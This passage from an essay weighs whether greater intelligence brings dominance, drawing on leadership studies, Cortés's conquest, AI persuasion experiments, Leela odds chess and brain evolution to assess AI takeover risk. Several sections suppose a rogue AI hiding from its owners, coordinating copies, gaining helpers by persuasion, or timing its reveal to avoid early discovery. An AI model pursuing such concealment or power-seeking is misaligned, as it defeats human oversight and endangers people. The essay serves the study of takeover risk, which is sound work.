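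Much more data supports the rise than the fall. The managers' scores roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that only about ten of the 171 had an IQ of 130 or more. The study also measured how people perceived these managers, and Antonakis and colleagues warn against concluding that high intelligence makes leaders objectively worse. They note that American presidents' estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, even though the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins. Scholars made both the intelligence estimates and the performance ratings after the fact, so a president's reputation may have raised both. Antonakis and colleagues also expect the best IQ to be higher for chief executives, whose work depends less on personal rapport.

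The theory's most doubtful assumption, when applied to a more capable agent, is that the leader never simplifies his message. The theory assumes this because simplifying may seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. But a good teacher can explain fractions to a ten-year-old without lecturing on number theory, and an agent that is more capable in the broad sense should be better at this than most teachers. If the leader can adjust how he speaks, the penalty for being too clever mostly disappears.

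### Beyond the human range

Correcting for range restriction restores only the spread of intelligence found among people, so it can't be used to predict how an agent far outside that spread would perform. Extending the correlation of 0.27 in a straight line implies that an agent ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be 2.7 standard deviations better than average as a leader, about as good as the best person in a crowd of 300. The curve that Antonakis and colleagues fitted implies, on its average coefficients, that the same agent would be about 18 standard deviations worse than average, which is absurd. Both the line and the curve describe ordinary managers tolerably well, but that is no reason to believe either prediction for this agent.

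Another reason not to extrapolate from these studies is that they compare people who share a language, live under the same laws and can all use the same tools. For comparison, finding that cleverness had hardly any relation to rank within a troop of chimpanzees wouldn't help us predict what would happen to the troop when people with chainsaws arrived. The human data are good evidence against the idea that a slightly cleverer person will come to dominate the rest, but they are almost no evidence either way about very large gaps in intelligence.

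### Cortés in Mexico

No data exist on such gaps, so people who study AI risk have looked for small groups that took over large societies. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo collected three cases in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argued that these men were not vastly superior to their opponents, so an AI might not need to be vastly superior to humanity to take over.

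Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, some 16 horses and a few cannon. The Mexica, often called the Aztecs, ruled an empire of several million people from the island city of Tenochtitlan. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala, a state long at war with the Mexica, entered Tenochtitlan in November and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. In the summer of 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then struck the city and killed many of its people, including Moctezuma's successor. Cortés came back in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards, 13 small ships built for the surrounding lake, and tens of thousands of local allies. The city fell after a siege of about three months.

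Historians object to calling the Spanish defeat of the Mexica a conquest by a few hundred men. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses that far more indigenous fighters than Spaniards fought on the Spanish side, and that they had their own reasons for fighting the Mexica. Much of the traditional story comes from Cortés's letters to the king, in which he defended an expedition that the governor of Cuba had tried to stop. On Restall's reading, Cortés joined a war between Mesoamerican states as much as he led one. Historians also object that smallpox caused much of the death toll.

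Kokotajlo answers the objection about disease with the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period, among peoples who had lived with Old World diseases for centuries. This is a fair reply, although holding ports with a strong navy is a lesser feat than ruling the lands behind them. In Mexico, Cortés entered the capital and captured its ruler before the epidemic began, so he needed smallpox for neither. But the Mexica drove him out within eight months, and his lasting victory came after the epidemic, with far more allies.

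Only some of Cortés's advantages were cognitive. He was good at finding out who resented the Mexica and forming alliances with them. To do this he relied on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, so part of this advantage was hers. The Spaniards also had almost thirty years' experience of conquest in the Caribbean, where they had learned to seize local rulers. Steel, horses, guns and ships were resources he arrived with. Smallpox was luck, and finding the empire surrounded by enemies was largely luck too.

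Nothing suggests that Cortés was more intelligent than Moctezuma. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), argues that the story of the Mexica taking him for a god was invented later, and that they lost because the Spanish had better technology. The conquest is therefore weak evidence that superior intelligence leads to dominance. It is better evidence that a small group of newcomers can threaten a society with far greater numbers and wealth. The Spanish could use existing local divisions, and many people had sensible short-term reasons to help them. Tlaxcala, for example, wanted to be rid of the Mexica, but it then came under the rule of the Spanish crown.

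Cortés himself did not achieve dominance. The crown made him governor in 1522, suspended him within a few years, and later sent a viceroy to rule the land he had taken. Officials and settlers accepted the authority of a king who had never seen Mexico, and Cortés could not replace it with his own.

### Copies of one AI as an organisation

People need authority, wages and trust to act together because they have different aims. An AI might avoid this problem by working with copies of itself. A reader commenting on a repost of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that thousands of copies, identical except for their immediate context, could pursue collective goals in ways that humans would find hard to prevent or even detect. Human organisations have to combine people who can plan with others who can command loyalty, and who ends up in charge depends on complicated social forces.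 In a group of AI copies, every member could have both abilities.

The reply is a strong answer to the objection that a lone genius could not get anyone to follow it. It also weakens the analogy with Putin. His officers misled him to protect their careers, but a copy that wants exactly what the original wants would not have that reason to mislead it. Companies spend a great deal on contracts, managers and auditors because their employees might cheat them, and a company of such copies could save much of that money.

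But copies don't necessarily have the same goals. If two rival shops each buy a copy of the same program and tell it to maximise the shop's profits, the copies' goals conflict. Whether copies cooperate depends on whether their goals refer to a shared outcome or to each copy's own task. Copies also make the same mistakes. A forged invoice that fools one will probably fool them all, whereas somebody in an ordinary office might know the supplier and call to check.

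Agreement among the copies also gives them no authority over anyone else. They could run a company superbly, but they would still need a court to enforce its contracts and a utility to supply its electricity. The human owners of Patel's automated firms would provide these things from the start. A group of copies hiding from its owners would have to obtain them by deception or do without them.

### Persuasion as a skill

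The other reply is that an agent can win authority and trust by talking to people, and talking is a cognitive skill. Good experimental evidence now supports this reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Each participant chatted by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

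The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, with cash prizes of £1,000 on offer. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points more than the control conversation. Elite debaters moved opinions by 6.0 points less than the AI. Some of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments, but the gap was still 4.1 points. In the third experiment, canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers moved opinions by 5.9 points less than the AI.

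In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims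 were false.

The AI's speed is still an advantage, and running more copies would multiply it. But it suggests that the AI won by supplying more material, and there is no sign that it found arguments too subtle for a good debater to think of. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests remains largely untested, because giving a few pence of a bonus to a children's charity hardly goes against a person's interests.

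The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the researchers did not test this.

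Participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger about matters on which they had little to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to speech, in-person meetings, or people who already know and trust each other. A bank manager asked to release a large sum has been trained to be suspicious, must get a colleague's approval, and may lose her job if she is wrong. But a persuader who can hold a million conversations at once could succeed even if most bank managers refused.

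Persuasion also has to reach people through accounts and platforms that somebody controls. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that much of the power gained from persuasion could go to governments, companies and campaigns that can already afford to reach large audiences, or to the AI companies, which can decide what their models argue for. If the models just follow instructions, better persuasion increases the power of whoever instructs them. An AI with aims of its own could use the same skill to gain helpers, but they would have to stay loyal for longer than most of these participants stayed persuaded.

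## How much material offsets superior skill in chess

Chess allows a cleaner test of skill against resources than the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where nobody can separate the contribution of steel and horses from that of skilful diplomacy. When two players of very different strength want an even game, the stronger one can give piece odds, which means starting without one or more pieces and so with fewer resources. The results of such games show roughly how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill, as measured by the players' ratings.

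The ratings come from a system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. If the stronger player leads by *d* rating points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of *E* = 1/11, or about 9%. Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess’s rating stalemate* (2026) explains that most chess rating systems count a draw as half a win. A score of 9% could therefore mean nine wins or eighteen draws in a hundred games, with the rest lost.

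### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal put his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish 14's at 3,549. With a gap of 2,449 points, the Elo formula puts his chance of winning at about one in 1.3 million (10^(2449/400) ≈ 1.3 million). He thinks his real chance was even lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

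He then removed some of Stockfish's pieces. When the engine had no queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it had no bishops, he won two and lost two. When it was missing a rook, he lost about 20 games before he drew one, and played about 30 more before he won one. He summarises these results as win rates of about 90%, 50% and 2%. When he removed only a knight, he lost every game.

Solving the formula for the rating difference gives *d* = 400 × log₁₀((1 − *E*)/*E*), where *E* is the score. Against this one opponent, Stockfish played like someone rated about 1,780 without a rook, 1,100 without its bishops, and about 720 without its queen. The 1,100 figure is very uncertain, since a player with only a 20% chance of winning each game would still win exactly two out of four about 15% of the time.

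At queen odds, he tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. On the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. He started with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, although the difference is still 9 points. Exchanges also leave the engine fewer pieces for setting traps.

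The rook was much less useful to him than two bishops, although standard piece values put them only a point apart. He explains that a rook sits in the corner until late in the game, so he had to survive the opening against Stockfish as if material were equal. By the time the extra rook could join in, he had usually lost most of his lead.

titotal wrote the essay to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a far more capable AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles argued that the details hardly matter because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replies that he can beat one, given an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers, they could have an enormous advantage in resources. He adds that a less intelligent AI that people control might defeat a more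 intelligent one that they don't.

This refutes the idea that a large enough gap in ability makes resources irrelevant. It doesn't establish that people would discover the AI early, and one reader objected that an AI would avoid revealing itself at its weakest moment. titotal admits he can't tell what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict. Stockfish also isn't designed to play without a queen, which is a problem for his measurement.

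### Engines built for a handicap

An ordinary chess engine searches for the move that turns out best against the strongest replies it can find. This works well in an even game, but an engine playing without its queen loses to good play whatever it does. Its best chance is that the opponent makes a mistake, and a search that assumes good replies is poor at finding moves that make mistakes more likely.

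Developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, have built versions designed to start the game without some of their pieces. The engine's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores what might follow. The first odds versions used an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They were not very strong. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that an early version without a queen performed at about 1,800 on the rapid-chess scale of Lichess, a free chess website. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes how the network, when playing without bishops, evaluated positions as though it still had them.

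The developers then trained networks on handicap games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, and his fellow developer Kolby McGowan explained the method in a forum thread. Kaufman recalls in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network. In these games, Leela played a piece or more down against another network that imitates human play. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned handicap play for one side and human play for the other, including the moves that people tend to miss.

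Ordinary search keeps returning to the moves that have turned out best so far for each side, so the longer it runs, the better the replies it expects from the opponent. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, February 2025) changes this for the opponent's moves only. Once a position where the opponent is to move has been visited *N* times, the program selects each reply with probability *n*/*N* on every later visit, where *n* is the number of those first *N* visits that went to that reply. It does this even if the reply has since turned out to be a blunder. The program's own moves still improve with deeper search.

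Suppose Leela can set a trap that gives it a 60% chance of winning if the opponent makes a natural-looking capture, but only 2% if the opponent finds a quiet retreat. A safe move would give Leela 5%. Ordinary search eventually finds the retreat, so it values the trap at 2% and plays the safe move. If seven of the first ten visits went to the capture, search-contempt values the trap at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 43%, and sets it.

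Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. These are the percentages of games that the side without a queen won:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, examining 20,000 positions instead of 800 made the program worse, because it found more refutations that its opponent would have missed. More calculation helps only if the program models its opponent reasonably well. Joshi reports that search-contempt also gained the Leela programs about 150 rating points against people online. However, a program designed to exploit blunders makes some moves that a good opponent can punish. McGowan says that a later version therefore uses ordinary search for part of its calculation.

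The odds programs also avoid exchanges, which makes titotal's method harder to use. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that trailing by 9 to 8 is better than trailing by 5 to 4. He thinks avoiding exchanges is right against any opponent, including another engine, and not only against humans, as one player had thought. So the improvement comes partly from better handicap play in general, not just from exploiting human error.

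### Results against strong players

In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara won 7–3 in rapid and blitz games against a Leela program that used an ordinary network and played without a knight. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that later that year, a network trained for the handicap played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same odds, with 15 minutes each and 10 seconds added per move. It won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best earlier result by an engine at that speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches against grandmasters.

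Blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, have been even more one-sided. Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, scored 12.5% in 16 games against Leela at knight odds. Others in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games, without a win. In mid-2025, Nakamura lost a 14-game blitz match 9.5–4.5 to Leela, which played without a rook.

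People do much better against chess engines when they have time to think. In January 2025, the 60-year-old grandmaster Joel Benjamin won an eight-game match at knight odds 4.5–3.5, with an hour per game and 30 seconds added per move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* attributes his two wins, in the first two games, to closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a long-standing weakness of engines.

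The best evidence at slow speeds comes from 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players met at a Jerusalem chess club to play Leela online for prize money. They had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games at rook odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. That 71% score corresponds to a lead of 155 Elo points. The humans had an average rating of 2,166, so Leela without a rook performed at 2,321. Its true performance may be higher, because many of the players were teenagers or in their early twenties, whose ratings often lag behind their improvement.

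Nobody won a game at these odds with an accuracy below 97%, as calculated by Lichess from the Stockfish engine's evaluations of a player's moves. Some players lost with 90–92%. Leela usually won by complicating the position and gradually reducing its disadvantage, until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close. The five human winners simplified into endgames that they could win. Five wins are too few to establish 97% as a threshold, but the pattern suggests that even a master with an extra rook has little room for error.

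### Skill, time and the price of a piece

An extra piece is worth more rating points when the weaker player is more skilled. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. It is worth about 600 for a player rated 1,800 and about 300 for one rated 1,100. For an average eight-year-old it might be worth 50, because weak players soon give a piece back by accident. When titotal was a child, his father could beat him after giving up a queen at the start, but Stockfish can't do that against him now. The weaker side needs some skill to make use of its resources.

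Thinking time matters at least as much as material. In blitz games at rook odds against players in the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2,909. Its performance in the slower Jerusalem games was almost 600 points lower. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that, at the slow speed, Leela would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2,400 at rook odds or 2,600 at knight odds. Giving the human 90 minutes instead of playing blitz therefore changes the result about three times as much as removing a rook instead of a knight.

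In March 2026, Kaufman ran a contest offering $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela, which would start without its queen while the human started without one knight. In the discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that blitz proves nothing because people make blind errors at that speed. Kaufman replied that long games would attract more cheating, and that one should estimate Leela's strength in slow games by subtracting several hundred points from its blitz performance.

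At three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several more grandmasters still failed, but Jeffery Xiong, whose international blitz rating is above 2,700, won 20–14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) adds that he had a losing record on his first day and credited his win partly to earlier practice against the queen-odds program. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. It often played for closed positions where the human couldn't make progress without giving material back. Kaufman then opened a blitz challenge at two-knight odds on 21 March, and expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

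The extra queen that gave titotal a score of about 90% against Stockfish might give him only a few per cent against a program designed to play without a queen. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that breaking even with its queen-odds program at blitz now takes nearly the strength of an international master, or a rating of about 2,400. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,100 would score about one point in 1,800 games against such an opponent. If plenty of thinking time lowered the program's performance by 600 points, as it did at rook odds, the same player would score about 2%. This estimate is rough because it applies figures from masters to an amateur.

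With enough extra material, even a beginner can beat Leela. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, someone who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess reports beating Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. It took about nine attempts, and the method was again to exchange pieces. According to the analysis, the data may overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing play more games. Many also play as fast as Leela when they could take their time.

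For the argument about rogue AI, this means resources can protect a less capable side, but a resource advantage that is safe against one opponent may be far too small against another with a better model of the defender's mistakes. Those mistakes are also a form of irrational behaviour, and they helped the stronger player.

### Where chess misleads

Real conflicts differ from odds chess in some ways that favour the more capable side and others that favour its opponent. Chess has fixed rules, and neither player can invent a new piece. In a real conflict, the more capable side gains an advantage by developing new technology, if it has time. But the side that controls the buildings and the law can also change the rules, for instance by cutting off the power.

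Nothing is hidden on a chessboard, but Bostrom's takeover scenario depends on secrecy. Secrecy mostly helps a capable agent that is short of resources, though defenders can use it too. A bank doesn't tell thieves which of its accounts are bait, so an agent that can't identify them takes a risk with each one. Chess pieces also never change sides, whereas titotal expects defections and betrayal to favour the more intelligent party, as they favoured Cortés.

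Chess players take turns, so a player who thinks a thousand times faster still gets only one move per turn. A computer program attacking a network may take thousands of actions before a person responds to the first, which favours the program wherever physical processes don't limit its speed.

The size of the handicap is probably the difference from chess that most favours humanity. A player giving queen odds has 30 points of material against 39, whereas a newly discovered rogue AI might have a few stolen computers against the world's governments and armies. No chess handicap comes close to that imbalance, although the chess ratio doesn't transfer to war, where generals have won battles when outnumbered by much more than 39 to 30. The AI's disadvantage would be much smaller if people had already put AI systems in charge of many factories and weapons.

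Practice could help either side. Leela's developers had hundreds of thousands of training games in which losing did no harm, but an AI trying to seize power would have no such record of attempts against real governments. It might partly make up for this by studying how people have behaved in other conflicts. Humans would lose the benefit of practice too. Xiong lost on his first day and came back to win, and titotal needed about 50 games to win one at rook odds, but a society that permanently lost control could not try again.

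## What intelligence costs and gains in evolution

The cleverest animals have not come to dominate most evolutionary contests. Most animals learn only moderately well, and most living things have no brain at all. If greater intelligence reliably won, natural selection would probably have made it common. The usual explanation is that brains need a lot of energy, so an animal can lose more by growing a bigger brain than it gains by using it.

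The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and up to half in infants. Kawecki points out in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that this energy is not available for growth, reproduction or immune defence. A baby's large head also makes childbirth dangerous. And a brain that relies on learning takes years to become useful, during which the animal has no offspring and may starve or get eaten.

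Let *B*(*x*) be the number of surviving offspring that an animal gains from having a brain of size *x*, and *C*(*x*) the number it loses by paying for that brain. Selection favours a slightly larger brain as long as the marginal benefit exceeds the marginal cost,

*B*′(*x*) > *C*′(*x*),

and growth stops where the two are equal. A brain can therefore be extremely useful as a whole and still not be worth enlarging. A squirrel that remembers where it buried 80 of its 100 nuts may get through the winter comfortably, in which case the tissue needed to remember ten more would cost it food and gain it almost nothing.

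A larger brain often improves survival but lowers fertility. An animal has to be alive to breed, so its reproductive success is roughly its survival multiplied by its fertility. Selection therefore favours a larger brain only if it raises survival by a larger factor than it lowers fertility. Selection also depends only on how each brain performs against slightly different ones in the present environment. It doesn't favour a change that reduces reproductive success now, even if that change would lead to a much more useful brain in a thousand generations.

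### Fruit flies bred to learn

*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* gives three reasons why a species might not evolve to learn better. Better learning may bring no advantage, the species may lack the genetic variation for it, or its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. Experimenters can test the second and third reasons by breeding animals for better learning and seeing what else changes.

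In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred flies for learning ability over 51 generations. In each generation, the flies could lay eggs on a surface flavoured with orange or one flavoured with pineapple. For the first three hours, one of the two contained quinine, which flies can taste as bitter but cannot smell. They then offered both flavours without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which one had been bitter left more descendants. The good flavour alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for one flavour did not help.

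The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but all the selected populations showed it within about two dozen generations. They learned faster than unselected flies and remembered for longer. They also became better at avoiding a smell that the researchers had paired with violent shaking, so they had evolved something more general than a changed preference for fruit. Evidently, the original flies' poor learning was not due to a lack of genetic variation.

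Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, then tested whether better learning reduced the flies' fitness. They put eggs from either the selected or the unselected populations in vials with a standard white-eyed strain, and supplied so little food that fewer than half of the larvae reached adulthood. Flies from the unselected populations made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while the better learners from the selected populations made up about 55% in theirs. Crosses between populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation for the difference.

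When food was plentiful, the better learners matched the other flies in growth, survival to adulthood and egg-laying when young, but their lives were shorter, by 15% for females and 10% for males. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that young flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40% worse. Kawecki considers the disadvantage to larvae more important, since wild flies hardly ever live long enough to grow old.

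Other abilities have this drawback too. According to *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete*, breeding flies for fast development or disease resistance has also made their larvae worse competitors. In *Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity*, flies bred to resist parasitic wasps survived less than half as well as ordinary flies when food was short. A fly that puts more into any one ability, including learning, seems to have less for the rest.

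Faster learning does not always bring a large disadvantage, either. *What are the costs of learning?* reports a similar experiment on a parasitic wasp, and comes closest to a failed replication of the result in flies. Wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as the others, carried as much fat and were as fertile. The only sign of a disadvantage was that the improvement gradually disappeared once the researchers stopped selecting for it. Both results may be right, because the species differ and these wasps did not have to compete for scarce food as larvae.

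The benefit of intelligence can also change. Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, so they no longer had to find females or fight off rivals. After a few dozen generations, the flies had become worse at learning (The New York Times, 2014).

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies for brain size rather than for a skill. A guppy's brain can't be weighed while the fish is alive, so they let each pair breed before dissecting the parents. They started one line with the offspring of the pairs that had the largest brains for their body size, and another with the offspring of the pairs that had the smallest. They did this in three separate populations. After two generations, the lines differed in brain size by 9%.

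Large-brained female fish were better at learning whether a card with two symbols or one with four marked the side of the tank with food. Large-brained males showed no advantage in this test, but *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reports that they learned their way through a maze to a female faster. However, large-brained fish had smaller guts and, according to National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal costs of big brains*, produced 19% fewer offspring.

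Two other biologists, Sue Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that the first test had measured learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or that large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish had no other food and all of them ate, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference. These are good answers, but the large-brained fish's advantage has limits. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, trained 96 females to find food under a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times. The large-brained fish relearned faster after a switch and had better memories, but no fish worked out that the colours would keep switching.

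Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, tested whether larger brains help guppies survive by stocking six artificial streams with 800 guppies each and later adding a predator, the pike cichlid. After 13 weeks with the predator, 50.2% of the large-brained females were alive, against 43.6% of the small-brained ones, a relative gain of 15%. Large-brained males survived no better than small-brained ones. They were also more colourful, which may have made them easier to see. The large-brained females may have survived better because they take fewer risks. Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, found that large-brained females spent less time swimming up to inspect a model predator.

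We can put these figures into the condition for a rough estimate. Raising survival by 15% and cutting fertility by 19% gives 1.15 × 0.81, or about 0.93, so the large-brained females would leave about 7% fewer offspring. Survival would have to rise by 23% for them to break even. The two figures come from different generations and conditions, and a female that lives longer may have extra broods, so the true balance could easily go the other way. It would also depend on the number of predators. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, found that in safe tanks with plenty of food, large-brained guppies lived 1,044 days on average and small-brained ones 1,274.

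Later work on predators has given mixed results. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, let a cichlid eat most of a tank of ordinary guppies, then compared the survivors' brains with those of fish protected by a transparent wall. Among large females, the survivors had relatively larger brains, but among small females they had relatively smaller ones. Males showed no difference. *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases* cites studies of wild fish in Trinidad that variously link predators with larger brains, smaller brains or neither. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild than quicker ones, though this was only a correlation.

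None of these experiments measured power over a rival, but they do explain why clever species are rare. Animals could have evolved to be much cleverer, but in many conditions this would have brought no net benefit. National Geographic also describes a "grey ceiling", a brain size at which a species breeds so slowly that it risks extinction.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans evolved well past the level of intelligence at which other species stopped. Our brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees'. Humans number more than eight billion, while there are probably fewer than 300,000 wild chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on what people do with their forests. People who worry about AI often argue from this that a modest difference in intelligence gave us dominance over chimpanzees, and that something more intelligent than us could dominate us in the same way.

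David Chapman objects in his book *Better without AI* that people have had brains of roughly modern size for about 300,000 years but were no more powerful than chimpanzees for most of that time. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only in the last few thousand years. The industrial revolution increased that power again, almost certainly not because people had become innately cleverer.

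Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. Long before farming, people controlled fire, killed animals much larger than themselves and crossed the sea to Australia, while chimpanzees stayed in the forests and woodlands of Africa. But his main point still holds, because most of the present gap in power between people and chimpanzees opened up while the gap in innate intelligence hardly changed. A hunter of 50,000 years ago could probably have learned to drive a bulldozer if she had grown up in a modern city, but nobody in her own time could have built one.

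The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains this with cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds a little. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who got into trouble where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and began eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. They didn't know how to prepare it, and raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died even though they had plenty of nardoo to eat. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone, but working out from scratch how to make a poisonous fern safe takes much more time than they had.

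In 2004, Henrich published a simple model of how such knowledge grows or disappears. Everybody in a group of *N* learners tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread *β*, so in a large group somebody will probably do better than the original by luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by about

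Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill accumulates only if ln *N* is greater than *α*/*β* − 0.577. When *α*/*β* is 7, the group must have more than about 616 people, and any smaller group gradually loses the skill. Some archaeologists dispute that population size explains actual changes in ancient technology, but the model shows how equally clever groups could end up with very different tools.

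The best reply to Chapman and Henrich is that chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate a culture and have accumulated very little. They do learn from one another, for instance how to crack nuts with wooden or stone hammers. In a 2024 experiment by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, some chimpanzees even learned from a trained companion how to open a food dispenser that none had worked out in three months. But they are much worse at learning from others than we are. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at judging quantities and physical causes, and much better at learning from a demonstration.

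Henrich's formula shows how much such a difference could matter. If better copying reduces *α*/*β* from 7 to 5, the group needs only about 83 members instead of 616. In a species that lives in groups of 200, a fairly small improvement in copying would let knowledge accumulate instead of decaying. On this account, human dominance required a mental ability but came from what many people did with it over a very long time.

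Culture may also have changed the costs and benefits of the brain. The more there is to learn from others, the greater the marginal benefit of being a good learner. Cooking made food easier to digest, which may have let our ancestors manage with smaller guts and spend the energy on brains. This trade-off between guts and brains, which the anthropologist Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995, is controversial. National Geographic describes a study by Karin Isler that found no sign of it across mammals, although large-brained species did carry less fat.

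The chimpanzee comparison is therefore decent evidence that a difference in mental abilities can lead to dominance, though it is poor evidence of how quickly that happens. It is a single case, and the difference may have mattered so much because it took humans over a threshold. We can't tell from it how much a further increase in ability would help an agent facing people, who are already over that threshold and can also learn from the agent.

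### Rivals without brains

Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years and will probably outlast us, but most of them don't compete with us for anything, so their longevity is a poor argument against intelligence. Pathogens are a better test. LeCun's remark, quoted earlier, that a virus can kill a person is plainly true. The bacterium that caused the Black Death has no neurons, yet it killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in a few years.

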